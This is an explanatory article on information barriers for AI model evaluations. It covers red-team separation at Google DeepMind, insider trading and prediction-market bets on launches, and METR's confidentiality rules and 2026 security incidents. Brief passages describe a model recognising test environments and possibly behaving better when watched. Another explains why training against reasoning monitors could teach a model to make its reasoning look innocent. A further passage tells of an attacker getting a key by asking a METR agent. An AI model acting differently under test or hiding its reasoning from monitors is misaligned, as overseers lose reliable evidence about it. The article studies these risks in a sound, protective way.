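# Who may see an AI model's test results before release: information barriers for evaluators with ties to developers

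## What pre-release access is and why it needs barriers

Pre-release access is permission to use an AI model, or to see its test results, before the public can. Developers (companies that build large models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic) give it to some of their own employees and some outsiders, who test what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. These testers learn things that rivals, investors and criminals would like to know, and many have some tie to the company whose model they judge. For both reasons, developers, testing organisations and governments have set up information barriers, or firewalls, which are rules or technical controls that stop information passing between people whose roles or interests conflict.

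### From the end of training to release

After a model's main training run, engineers train it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and they build filters around it. The model is tested at several points during this process. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members are frontier developers, internal teams typically test in two stages, either of which outsiders may support. They first assess how capable the model is in dangerous areas, then whether the protections against misuse are good enough. Managers decide whether to release the model, and the developer usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's behaviour and risks.

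Quite a few people see a model's test results before release. Inside the company, they include the safety staff who run the tests, the engineers who want to know what to fix, the executives who decide on release, and the lawyers and press officers who read drafts of the system card. Third-party evaluators also see results. The term covers any tester outside the developer, with or without ties to it. These evaluators may be government institutes, non-profit groups, commercial firms, or individual experts whom the developer hires for a few days.

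Anyone who sees a model's test results before release could misuse them. The simplest misuse is a leak to a competitor or a journalist. A tester who learns that a model will disappoint could also sell shares in the developer, or in a company that depends on it, before the release. Drug trials carry a similar risk. The US drug regulator's guidance *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (FDA, 2006) lists protection from "securities issues" among the reasons to keep a drug company from seeing interim results of its own trial. An engineer who learns which questions the model failed can train it on those questions, which raises its score without improving the ability being tested.

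Somebody can also soften a finding. "The model gave working instructions in three of ten attempts" becomes "the model showed limited ability", and a reader of the system card has no way to notice. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that public information rarely lets a reader judge whether someone softened or withheld a negative result.

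### Three flows

A barrier can block three different flows, and a rule that blocks one may do nothing about the others.

Testers can leak confidential information about a model. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues observe in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that a developer has more to lose from this before release than after it, since competitors have not yet seen the product. A leak can also do more than commercial harm if it reveals a working way around the safeguards that the developer has not yet fixed. The usual tool is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids passing on confidential information. A need-to-know rule goes further and lets only people whose task requires a piece of information see it, even within the testing organisation. METR, a non-profit that tests models, uses codenames for this purpose. Someone may also redact a report, removing the confidential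 passages, before it goes to people without access.

**Test content leaking to the developer.** Here the secret belongs to the tester. It is also hard to keep, because a tester usually sends the questions to a model that runs on the developer's own computers, so that the act of testing delivers them. If they reach the training data, the score stops meaning much. Suppose a model can honestly solve a share *p* of a test, a share *f* of the questions has leaked, and training on the leaked ones makes the model get all of them right. Its score is then

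*f* + (1 − *f*) × *p*

If *p* is 40% and half the questions have leaked, the model scores 70%. On a holdout set, meaning test questions kept from the developer or from the team that builds the model, it would still score about 40%, and the gap would expose the leak. The makers of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, have used a holdout set. Testers also have reason to keep questions about pathogens or cyberattacks secret, because the questions themselves can help an attacker. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, summarises a post in which its Canadian counterpart argues for maximum transparency about tests but would still withhold such material to prevent misuse and contamination of training data.

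**Pressure or private interest can influence a tester's judgement** even if no documents are shared. A testing firm that depends on repeat business from developers has a reason to produce favourable assessments, as Thurnherr and colleagues note, even if no developer asks for them. Brundage and colleagues describe safety teams inside companies under pressure to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. An NDA doesn't prevent any of this. Recusal, which removes a person with a conflict of interest from a particular evaluation, may help. So may limits on publication review, which is the developer's right to read, and sometimes block, an evaluator's text before it is published.

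### Kinds of affiliation

An affiliated evaluator is a tester with a tie to the developer. The ties come in several kinds, which the following invented cases illustrate:

- Employment: the tester is on the developer's payroll, or left it last year and would like to return.
- Payment: the developer pays a testing firm a fee for each model the firm examines.
- Shares: a tester at a non-profit still holds stock from an earlier job at the developer.
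- Ownership: the developer owns part of the company that runs the test, or owns the test questions.
- Family: the tester's husband leads the team that trained the model.
- Contract: a university group takes no money but has signed terms that let the developer end its access at any time.

The last kind of tie is easy to overlook because no money changes hands, but almost every third-party evaluator with pre-release access has one, since the access itself rests on an agreement. It is therefore seldom useful to ask only whether a tester has a tie. The FDA takes the same view of the outside experts who monitor drug trials. It treats their independence as a matter of degree, because the company running the trial generally selects and pays them. Its guidance also names a conflict that the list above leaves out. People with strong prior opinions about a treatment may be unable to read the data fairly,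 whatever their finances. A tester who has argued for years that a developer is reckless, or that fears about AI are silly, is in a comparable position.

### Confidentiality and independence

Confidentiality concerns who may know something. Independence concerns whose judgement is free. People tend to run the two together because the same rules govern both, and an example shows why that is a mistake. Imagine a developer, Alder, that has engaged a testing firm, Birch, to examine an unreleased model. They agree on this access table:

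| Person | Uses the model | Sees the test questions | Sees scores before release | May change the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who trains Alder's model | yes | no | no | no |
| Alder's publication reviewer | no | no | yes | yes |
| Birch's lead tester, with no personal tie to Alder | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Birch tester whose wife works at Alder | no | yes | no | no |

The reviewer's row is there to protect confidentiality. If Birch's draft describes a working method for getting past the safeguards, the reviewer can remove it before criminals read it. But the "yes" in the last column also lets the reviewer remove an embarrassing score, which gives Alder control over what Birch can report. Allowing the reviewer to remove security details but not conclusions would do less damage, though Alder would still decide what counts as a security detail unless Birch had somewhere to appeal.

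The row for the tester whose wife works at Alder is different because recusal both makes a leak less likely and keeps a private interest from affecting the scores. It also leaves the team with one fewer tester.

Now suppose Alder tightens the table so that only the lead tester at Birch may see scores. Fewer people can leak them, but no colleague can check the lead tester's reading of an ambiguous result, and the lead tester must argue alone if Alder disputes it. If Birch may instead show the raw scores to an outside critic before release, its conclusions become harder to distort, but the scores are more likely to leak. Confidentiality rules also affect information asymmetry, in which one side, usually the developer, knows relevant facts that the other does not. A strict rule preserves the asymmetry between the developer and the public, even when everyone involved acts in good faith.

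### Two older barriers

Banks faced conflicts of interest long before AI developers did. A large investment bank employs analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy, and investment bankers, who earn fees from the companies that issue those shares. The bankers can lose a client if an analyst writes a harsh report about it. In complaints filed in April 2003, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that ten firms had let their bankers exert inappropriate influence over analysts from about mid-1999. CNN Money's *Wall St. deal is finalized* (2003) describes an example from the settlement papers in which an analyst at UBS Warburg recommended the shares of a banking client, Interspeed, while privately saying that investors should bet against them. The firms and two analysts settled for $1.4 billion without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC's *Federal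 Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement*. About $430 million of that paid for research from independent firms.

The SEC's *Addendum A* sets out the settlement's working rules, few of which concern secrecy as such. Research and banking had to be physically separate and have separate reporting lines. Bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay, budgets, evaluations or choice of companies to cover, and analysts could no longer join sales pitches. The two sides could still talk about a deal, but only through research management or with a lawyer or compliance officer in the room. When analysts gave their views on a deal to the committee reviewing it, they had to have a chance to speak without the bankers present. An analyst's pay could still depend on the whole firm's results, including banking's.

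These undertakings have ended. The SEC (2025) consented to terminate them in December 2025, and the court approved. One reason was that Rule 2241, a general rule of the brokerage industry's regulator FINRA, had covered the same conflicts since 2015. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected in the *Wall Street Journal* and was particularly concerned about losing the chaperone requirement. FINRA's president, Cook, replied in *Time to Move On* that the rule still requires information barriers and applies to more than 250 additional firms, though he was defending his own organisation's work. His best evidence is a share offering planned in 2014. Analysts at several firms under the settlement solicited business improperly, as did an analyst at a firm outside it, so the stricter firewall had not prevented the conduct. Rule 2241 also forbids bankers to review draft research, whereas AI developers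 often read an evaluator's draft.

Drug trials are the other precedent, and there the barrier hides interim results from the company paying for the trial, known as the sponsor. A large trial compares patients on a new treatment with patients on something else, often for years. During that time the sponsor may have good reasons to change the plan, for instance to measure a different outcome. But if it has already seen which outcomes favour its drug, nobody can measure how far that knowledge shaped the change or remove the resulting bias. Many trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside experts who see the interim comparison. They can recommend stopping the trial if patients are coming to harm, but otherwise tell the sponsor little more than to continue. The sponsor can then change the plan without being influenced by the interim results.

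The FDA's 2006 guidance warns that someone who knows a trial's interim results may give them away by a facial expression. If a sponsor has a compelling need for interim data, the guidance suggests that it submit written questions, preferably ones with yes-or-no answers. The answers should go only to named employees who need them, and those employees should then stay out of managing the trial. A revised draft, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), keeps the same structure. The committee meets the sponsor in an open session to discuss matters such as recruitment, and discusses the comparative results in a closed one. The statistician who prepares the figures has no part in changing the trial. Neither version is binding, and the FDA has not finalised the draft, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, a blog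 post from a clinical-research company.

Like a holdout set, the trial committee keeps information from the party that could use it to steer the outcome. This arrangement only partly fits AI testing, because a drug does not change in the middle of a trial, whereas a developer is supposed to change its model when testers find a fault. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and America have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. The developers could not have done so without seeing any results, but in most cases a developer does not need the exact wording of the questions.

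### The dilemma

The people best able to test an AI model often have ties to its developers, a problem that both precedents share in a less acute form. Thurnherr and colleagues write that much of the expertise and data for designing tests sits in private companies, which have an interest in good results, and that outside testers partly depend on these companies for money. Government bodies are more independent and can work with classified information, but they cost more. The FDA describes the same trade-off for its committees, where too rigid a definition of independence would exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, since they are likely to have worked with the industry.

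Developers also have more reason to set terms when they give testers more access. OpenAI notes that early evaluations treated a model as a chatbot that answers a question, whereas current models use tools and keep track of information across many steps. Testing such a model properly may require long runs, full records of what the model did, and perhaps a version without its safeguards.

Developers currently set the terms of access largely case by case. According to Brundage and colleagues, access to non-public information typically comes through bespoke contracts that the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what is published. Assessors without conflicts of interest often lack the access they need to judge risk at all. Their proposed remedies include compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of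 engagement, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also suggest that only part of an audit team should see the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises and under a restrictive NDA. Some of the co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which test models, so they have a stake in wider access. Their account of the contracts may still be right, and they are among the few people outside the developers who have seen any. A tester who rejects such terms is not bound by them, but has to wait for the release and can then test only what every customer can.

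## Google DeepMind and OpenAI: limits on the developer's own staff

Most people who see a model's test results before release work for the developer. They get access through their jobs rather than a special agreement, so a barrier that limits them has to be inside the company. Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, describes one such barrier in its model cards, its equivalent of system cards.

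### A test team outside the model team

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes tests that run continuously during and after training to track the model's progress. It also describes human red teaming, in which specialists outside the model development team deliberately try to make the model break its rules. The development team receives "high-level findings" from these specialists. The *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card (August 2026) uses the same wording. The *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card (July 2026) places the red teamers in Google's Trust & Safety organization.

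Google DeepMind does not state in the Gemini 3 Pro card or the 3.7 Flash card whether the model team also gets the prompts, meaning the exact requests that the red teamers typed. A high-level finding might be that the model gives in too easily when a user puts a dangerous request inside a story, and the prompts would be the forty stories that worked. If the model team had those prompts, it could train the model to refuse exactly those forty, and the next round of testing would look successful even if the model still gave in to other stories.

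If the red teamers instead keep the stories to themselves as a holdout set, the model team has to write its own dangerous stories and train the model to refuse them. The red teamers then test the new version on their original forty. If it refuses those too, it has probably learned something about such stories in general.

Withheld prompts also correct an error that arises without any leak. Suppose the model team has 20 versions of a model, each of which gives a harmful answer to 10% of dangerous requests, and runs them all on its own set of 200 prompts. Chance will make some versions look safer than others. The typical size of the chance error in one version's score is

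√(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

If the errors are independent, the lowest measured failure rate among the 20 versions will on average be about 1.9 standard errors below the true rate of 10%, or roughly 6%. The team picks the version with that score and reports 6%, though nobody has cheated. On new prompts from the red teamers, the same version should fail about 10% of the time.

The correction works only if the model team can't use the second test to choose a version. If the red teamers sent back an exact score for each of the 20 versions, the team could pick one that scored well by luck on that test too, without seeing the prompts. So it helps that the findings are high-level, whether or not the prompts stay secret. It also helps if the red teamers test few versions.

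Google DeepMind applies similar logic to the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour. According to the safety report for its October 2026 model, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids training the model directly against these monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. A model trained against a monitor might learn to make its reasoning look innocent, and the monitor would then be of little use.

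A complete barrier between testers and the model team would also cause problems. The model team may misread a vague finding and fix the wrong thing. Testers also need to know what is new about a model to guess how it might fail. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), an account of Google DeepMind's methods, recommends that the people who try to foresee risks understand both a system's technical novelties and how such systems cause harm in society. Testers who never talk to the model's builders will know too little about the technical novelties.

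### Two teams with one employer

Keeping prompts from the model team protects the score, but it does much less to protect the judgement of the people who interpret it, because Google employs both groups and sets the launch date they both work towards. The 2003 settlement with the investment banks dealt with a similar problem by separating reporting lines and stopping bankers from influencing analysts' pay. The red teamers are in Trust & Safety, which suggests that they have a separate reporting line, though it must meet the model team's line somewhere near the top of Google. The Gemini 3 Pro and 3.7 Flash cards contain nothing about the red teamers' pay or budgets, or about what happens if one of them objects to a launch. The same conflict affects staff whose opinions serve as evidence, as in Anthropic's survey of its employees.

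Interpreting the tests of whether Gemini 3.7 Flash could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons required a lot of judgement. Google DeepMind sets a critical capability level for this danger, with a lower alert threshold for early warning. Some of the experts who tested the model got accurate and usable information from it at every stage of both scenarios they tried. The company concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model to get certain details. That conclusion is defensible if the concern is attackers with few resources, who couldn't steer the model as well. Someone more worried about trained biologists would give more weight to the best results than to the average. Google DeepMind made this judgement about its own product, and withholding prompts from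 the model team would not have changed it.

The card also gives less detail about the separated tests than about the automated ones. The company publishes figures for the automated tests. For instance, Gemini 3.7 Flash did 1.17 percentage points worse than Gemini 3.6 Flash on the main text safety test, though a manual review found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not serious. The company describes the red teaming results only in phrases such as "no egregious concerns". Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the Gemini 4 Argon report, where he found that the company switched between predecessors when making comparisons, so that the new model always came out ahead.

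The public may also have to wait for test results. In April 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the latest Gemini model had gone through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release. A week after first giving that statement, the company still had not published a model card, although the model was already in use.

Separation also cannot stop the model from detecting a test. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash can tell when it is in a testing environment, though it could not get around the restrictions there. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test can do so even on prompts it has never seen. Outside testers face the same difficulty, but they don't answer to Google's managers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks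 and manipulation.

### Who needs the results

Developers have published much less about who inside the company may see an unreleased model's results. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google DeepMind writes that its evaluations helped "inform decision-making" and that ethics and safety reviews took place before release. The card does not name the people who read the full results or gave the final approval.

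According to the card, the model met launch thresholds that expert teams set for child safety. For other content rules, the company reports only that the model did about as well as its predecessor or better. A fixed threshold makes a need-to-know rule easier to apply, because the executive who approves the launch could in principle learn only that the model passed, while the engineers learn what to repair. But that executive couldn't then ask about a borderline case like the weapons tests.

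A criminal case against a Google employee shows in more detail how a large developer guards information, although the information was not about AI models. In May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against a software engineer who had access to an internal data tool (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). According to the complaint, the tool had a banner with the words "Google Confidential" in red, and the engineer had certified that he understood the company's confidentiality and ethics policies. Prosecutors allege that he used the data to bet on a prediction market, and Fortune (2026) reports that the bets were on who would top Google's "Year in Search" list.

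If the allegations are true, neither the banner nor the signed policies stopped him. A need-to-know rule might not have either, because prosecutors say he had access in connection with his role. Such a rule reduces the number of people who could misuse a secret, but those who still have access can misuse it.

### Bets on a release

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if a future event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 30 cents therefore implies a probability of roughly 30%. An engineer who has seen a new model's results and thinks the true probability is 90% can expect to make 60 cents on each 30-cent contract. If the results are bad, the engineer can profit by betting against the event.

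The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee over trades in prediction markets about AI products, and noted that such markets have become common on Polymarket and Kalshi, the two best-known platforms. People can bet on when a product will launch, which company will lead in AI, or what a developer will be worth. If a market on the best model uses a public ranking to decide the outcome, an unreleased test score is close to a preview of that outcome.

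The dismissal became public in February 2026. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* cites a *Wired* report that OpenAI had investigated the employee, whom it did not name, and found they had used confidential company information in connection with prediction markets. Gizmodo also cites an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, which flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as probably based on inside knowledge of OpenAI, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video model Sora. In one case, 13 accounts with no earlier activity bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date of OpenAI's browser within 40 hours of its unveiling.

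That pattern is hard to explain by luck, but it does not show who owns the accounts. They could belong to employees, their friends, business partners or journalists with advance notice, and one person could have opened several. No public evidence links them to the dismissed employee. The flagged bets that Gizmodo describes were about launch dates rather than test scores, but the two are related because a model that fails its safety tests may launch late.

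Such a bet by a tester can do more harm than a leak, because it gives the tester a private interest in the result, much as shares in the developer would. A tester who has bet on a June launch, for example, gains by passing the model in May. A colleague who reviews the work has no reason to suspect the bet.

Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, defended informed trading in 2025 by saying it creates a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". He is partly right, because if people who know of a delay bet on it, the price falls and the public gets a hint before the company announces anything. But the public can't tell from the price whether the delay comes from a dangerous capability or a shortage of chips, and the insider profits at the expense of the people on the other side of the bet.

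Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated its policy to explicitly ban employees from using confidential information on prediction markets, and then fired the worker who broke the rule. Semafor approached more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and funds, and found that few had explicit rules. Google had no comment, although someone already appeared to have exploited its search data.

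The OpenAI policy, as reported, forbids the use of confidential information, so to enforce it the company has to show that a bet rested on something the employee knew from work. A flat ban on bets about one's own employer would be easier to enforce, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine recommends one, according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*. The firm also advises companies to make staff in sensitive roles disclose their accounts on forecasting markets, and to ban bets on those markets during the periods when staff may not trade shares. A ban tied to the employer would suit outside testers less well, because they may know the secrets of several developers without working for any of them. METR warns its staff about forecasting markets.

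Kalshi began to publicise its own enforcement in the same month as the OpenAI dismissal. According to GBH (2026), it suspended a video editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast and reported the editor to federal regulators. The editor had traded about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's videos, and investigators noticed "near-perfect trading success" on bets with low odds. The editor was fined $20,000. Kalshi closed two investigations in the same announcement, according to *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading* (Roberts, 2026).

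This method of detection depends on repeated bets, because one win at odds of one in ten could be luck, while five in a row would happen by luck only once in 100,000 attempts. An employee who bets on only one launch leaves no such record. The platform then has to look for other signs, such as a new account with a large stake, or rely on the developer to check who knew the launch date.

### Inside information at a listed developer

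The charges in the Google prosecution are commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, not violations of securities law. Prosecutors allege that the engineer misused information in breach of his duties to his employer. Securities law applies to shares, and it matters more as developers go public. Google's parent, Alphabet, has long been listed, and Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026.

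The main rule is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, a general ban on fraud in buying or selling securities. Courts apply it to people who trade on material information that is not public, if they breach a duty of trust to the company's shareholders or to the source of the information. The rule also covers shares in private companies, so it already applies to a developer's employees when they sell stock to a private investor. A stock market listing mainly gives them more opportunity to trade on such information, because they can then sell quickly to strangers in a large market. Prediction markets are often small by comparison. In November 2026 traders had put about $319,000 into Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, roughly what the 13 accounts staked on OpenAI's browser. Most of the betting favoured a valuation above $1.5 trillion.

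Whether a test result is material depends on what investors would make of it. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely consider it important. For an event that may not happen, courts weigh its probability against the size of its effect. Imagine a safety test that creates a 20% chance of a long delay to a developer's main model, and suppose the delay would cut the company's value by 10%. The expected loss is

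0.2 × 10% = 2%

which would be $30 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion. No fixed percentage makes a fact material, but a tester who sold shares on that knowledge would be taking a serious legal risk. A one-point gain on a coding test probably wouldn't count. The same delay would matter less to Alphabet's investors, since Alphabet also earns money from search and advertising.

Investors disagree about how much safety findings matter. In November 2026, Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their best internal models were too powerful to release safely. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) then told investors that models held back for safety reasons earn no revenue, and that a long delay could also hurt chip suppliers, data centre builders and cloud companies. But it acknowledged that markets had so far given safety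 concerns little weight, which a defendant could cite as evidence that such findings are not material.

Anthropic has considered making all employees sell their company shares through 10b5-1 plans, according to Reuters' *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*, from July 2026. Under such a plan, an employee commits in advance to sell, say, 100 shares on the first Monday of each month. The plan offers a legal defence against insider trading claims if the employee had no inside information when setting it up, because later test results then can't influence the sales. Companies typically use these plans only for top executives and certain finance and legal staff. Extending them to everyone makes sense at a company where ordinary engineers may know how the next model performs. But a plan for Anthropic's shares would not stop an employee from buying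 shares in a chip supplier or betting on a launch date.

The law on trading in other companies' shares is less settled. In 2024 a federal jury in California found Matthew Panuwat, an employee of the drug company Medivation, liable for insider trading. He had learned that Medivation was about to be acquired, then bought options on another drug company's shares. By analogy, an AI developer's employee who learns of a long delay and sells shares in a chip supplier could be liable. But one jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and Medivation's policy forbade staff to use its confidential information to trade in other companies' securities. The wording of a developer's policy may therefore matter a good deal.

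Testers at government institutes are also subject to the US Eddie Murphy Rule. It bars public employees, and outsiders who learn government secrets, from using those secrets to trade futures, options or swaps. According to Intelligize, the regulator of those markets has described a recent case as its first use of the rule.

It is also unsettled whether an NDA, the usual source of an outside tester's duty to the developer, bars the tester from trading on what they learn. Under the SEC's rules, a promise to keep information confidential is enough to create a duty not to trade on it. But in a 2009 case against the investor Mark Cuban, a federal trial court held that there must also be an agreement not to use the information. An appeals court revived the case the next year without settling that point. A developer can avoid the dispute by banning trading as well as disclosure in the tester's agreement.

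## METR: how a testing organisation limits what its own staff see

An outside testing organisation can hold several rival developers' secrets at once. METR, which studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their models, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. One of its researchers could carelessly reveal to one of these companies what another is about to release. In February 2026 METR described its precautions in *How We Protect Confidential Information*. They are meant mainly to prevent leaks in conversation and through computer systems, though they also limit what a disloyal employee could take.

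### Six levels of confidentiality

METR's policy sorts information into six levels. The lowest is public, and the highest is internally siloed, which most METR staff aren't allowed to see. The levels apply to test results and to METR's funding, policy work and relationships with developers. Slack channels and documents carry their level as a prefix, so staff don't have to remember it. Software enforces some of the rules. For instance, staff can't share a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing.

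The February post does not list the four levels in between. In *Update on Security at METR*, from August, METR (2026) gives a simplified scheme with four categories, which shows more concretely where the barrier falls:

| Category | Examples | Behind an information barrier? |
|---|---|---|
| Published | results and transcripts that METR has released | no |
| Generic model access | unpublished results from public models; keys to those models | no |
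| Sensitive model access | outputs of unreleased models; hidden reasoning; keys to models without safeguards | yes |
| Highly sensitive information | a model's architecture and training; release dates; a developer's internal incidents | yes |

A key here is a string of characters that, like a password, lets a program use a model. Hidden reasoning is text that a model writes while working out an answer and that developers often withhold from customers. More of METR's staff can see the organisation's own test tasks and methods, and METR eventually publishes much of that work.

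### One model, from first message to publication

Suppose that an invented developer, Alder, writes to METR in January asking it to test a model due for release in March. The people at METR who read the message know the developer's name and the planned date. METR gives the model an animal codename, such as "sleepy-heron". From then on, everyone at METR uses the codename, even two researchers who both know what it stands for, and by default they call Alder "the sleepy-heron lab". This way, they don't have to work out who else might be listening, and a colleague who overhears them learns only that METR has access to some unreleased model.

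METR then assigns, say, four researchers to the evaluation. Only they may know who made sleepy-heron, what it can do and when the tests will run. They also have to be careful how they name calendar events, because the screens outside METR's meeting rooms display the names. An event called "Alder results" would reveal protected information to anyone in the corridor.

Next, the four researchers make a secret fork of METR's code, a separate copy that only the team for that evaluation can open. METR's agents, the programs that let a model use tools and work through a long task, are normally public, and all its core staff can read the code that analyses results. If the team worked in the shared copy, a colleague might see them raise a time limit from eight hours to forty and guess that the new model can handle much longer tasks.

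During the tests, METR's systems check each request to sleepy-heron, and only the four researchers can send it prompts or read its answers. Someone else at METR who wrote one of the tasks would know the right answer, but not whether sleepy-heron found it.

In late February the team drafts its report. The developer may have a right to read it first, as OpenAI did when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under an NDA. METR's published policy does not specify which colleagues outside the team may also read the draft.

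Once Alder releases the model in March and METR publishes its report, the rest of METR's staff can learn the name and the published results. Some material stays behind the barrier. If Alder let the team read the model's hidden reasoning or use a version without safeguards, METR still treats those outputs as sensitive, and it treats whatever the team learned about the model's training as more sensitive still.

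### What an answer gives away

METR warns its staff that even confirming they don't have access to something can reveal information. For example, a journalist might know that METR is testing a model from one of four developers and think each equally likely. If a researcher truthfully rules out two of them, the probability for each of the others rises from 25% to 50%. A third denial identifies the developer without the researcher mentioning it. Denials can also reveal when access began. If the researcher said "no" in May and says "I can't comment" in June, the journalist can guess that access began in between.

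METR gives its staff standard responses so that they answer the same way whether or not there is anything to hide. Each new employee practises these responses in a one-to-one session with mock questioning. The drawback is that staff sometimes can't correct a false rumour, even when the correction would be harmless.

For similar reasons, staff may not comment on developers from private knowledge. A METR employee may say that a developer's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or that METR found one model better than another at certain tasks, as long as public information supports the claim. Outside official communications, METR asks staff to avoid sweeping remarks, such as "no developer has a model close to doing this task". A listener who knows that METR sees unreleased models may take such a remark as a report on those too, whereas the same remark from an ordinary commentator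 would be an opinion about public models. Listeners can also learn something if an employee who used to make the remark suddenly stops.

METR lists forecasting on public prediction markets among the easy ways to reveal confidential information by accident. If a researcher with a known account on a forecasting site raised their estimate of a March release from 30% to 80%, anyone who follows the account would have a good hint, even if the researcher stood to win nothing. When employees bet on their employer's products, the concern is mostly that they profit from a secret. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, addresses this financial side. It counts bets on the prediction market PredictIt as personal investments and forbids its staff to trade on material information that is not public.

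Some slips will happen anyway. METR asks staff to report possible lapses in a dedicated Slack channel, keeps a log of slips and near misses, and reviews them to find out what went wrong. It also praises people who handle secrets carefully. This probably works better than punishment alone, since an employee who expects to be punished for a badly named calendar event has a reason to delete it without reporting it. The log is internal, so outsiders can't tell how often METR's staff slip or whether the rate is falling.

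### Two security incidents in 2026

The August account describes two attacks on METR's systems, which give a better idea of how well the barriers work. In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that held a key to public models. The researcher had protected the server with a Google login, but an AI had written much of the app with little human checking, and a flaw in it silently switched the login off. For several days anyone on the internet could reach the app. An attacker found it and got the key by asking one of the agents. Over three weeks the attacker used up about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

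The separation of access worked in this case. The researcher had no permission to see sensitive material, so the stolen key gave access only to models that any customer could use.

METR was slow to notice the theft, however. Heavy use and strange error messages were normal in its tests of unreleased models, and that kind of key couldn't be given a spending limit. Siloing may also have contributed, though METR does not mention this. In an organisation with secret evaluations, a researcher who sees unexplained traffic can easily assume that it belongs to a project they aren't supposed to know about.

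In early May, someone tipped METR off that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent staff deceptive messages and used AI agents to search for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR accidentally left open a way to query a database through its public transcript viewer. Queries were supposed to return only published data, but a bug let a skilled user reach unpublished results. Those results should all have come from non-sensitive models, but METR had mistakenly put some sensitive model data in the same database.

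An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had also probed this part of the system in passing. METR believes they did not discover the bug or see any non-public data, because they would have had to exploit it, find the sensitive transcripts and download them without triggering any error messages.

This is plausible, but it is METR's own account. Several AI companies that work with METR read it before publication, and METR made minor wording changes in response. METR's security consultant, Calif, helped investigate. METR also says it has since extended its logging of database queries. This suggests its earlier records had gaps, but METR does not say whether they affected this investigation.

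The May incident matters more for the silo than the March theft, even if nobody took anything in May. METR's rules about who may read a transcript work only if someone files it in the right place. Once sensitive outputs were in a database meant for ordinary ones, the rules for ordinary data applied to them. Some METR staff outside the relevant evaluations may also have been able to read them, though METR does not discuss this possibility. A codename might have hidden the developer from a casual reader, but AI models often name their maker in their answers.

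METR has since moved its public applications to separate infrastructure, so that a mistake in one of them cannot expose internal data. It has also hired a security lead, made its credentials expire sooner and introduced a security review for applications that researchers want to put online. In February it had cited a SOC 2 Type I certification, a common security standard, but a Type I audit assesses only the design of an organisation's controls on a given date. It does not test whether staff follow them afterwards, such as whether a researcher keeps a key off a personal server a month later.

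### Comparison with the RUSI framework

METR's controls are its own invention in part, so it helps to set them against a more general list of risks. Two researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and a security researcher from the bank Santander compiled one with Google's support. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in all. They identify seven security risks when a developer lets outsiders test a closed model:

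- theft of the model, including by training an imitation on its answers
- reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the developer built it
- manipulation of the model itself
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive information
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each kind of access adds to each risk. For evaluation data and results, the only "high" rating is for accidental exposure, which happened in METR's database in May. Sending prompts to a model gets a "low" rating for the same risk. A prompt reveals little by accident until a tester has stored thousands of answers. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative.

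METR already uses many of the remedies that Hurel and colleagues propose. Its need-to-know rule, hardware-backed logins and periodic access reviews have counterparts in the framework. Hurel and colleagues also recommend that credentials expire automatically, and METR has decided to shorten the life of its credentials. A key that expired after a week would have cut short the three-week theft in March, unless the attacker had used the open server to get the replacement key.

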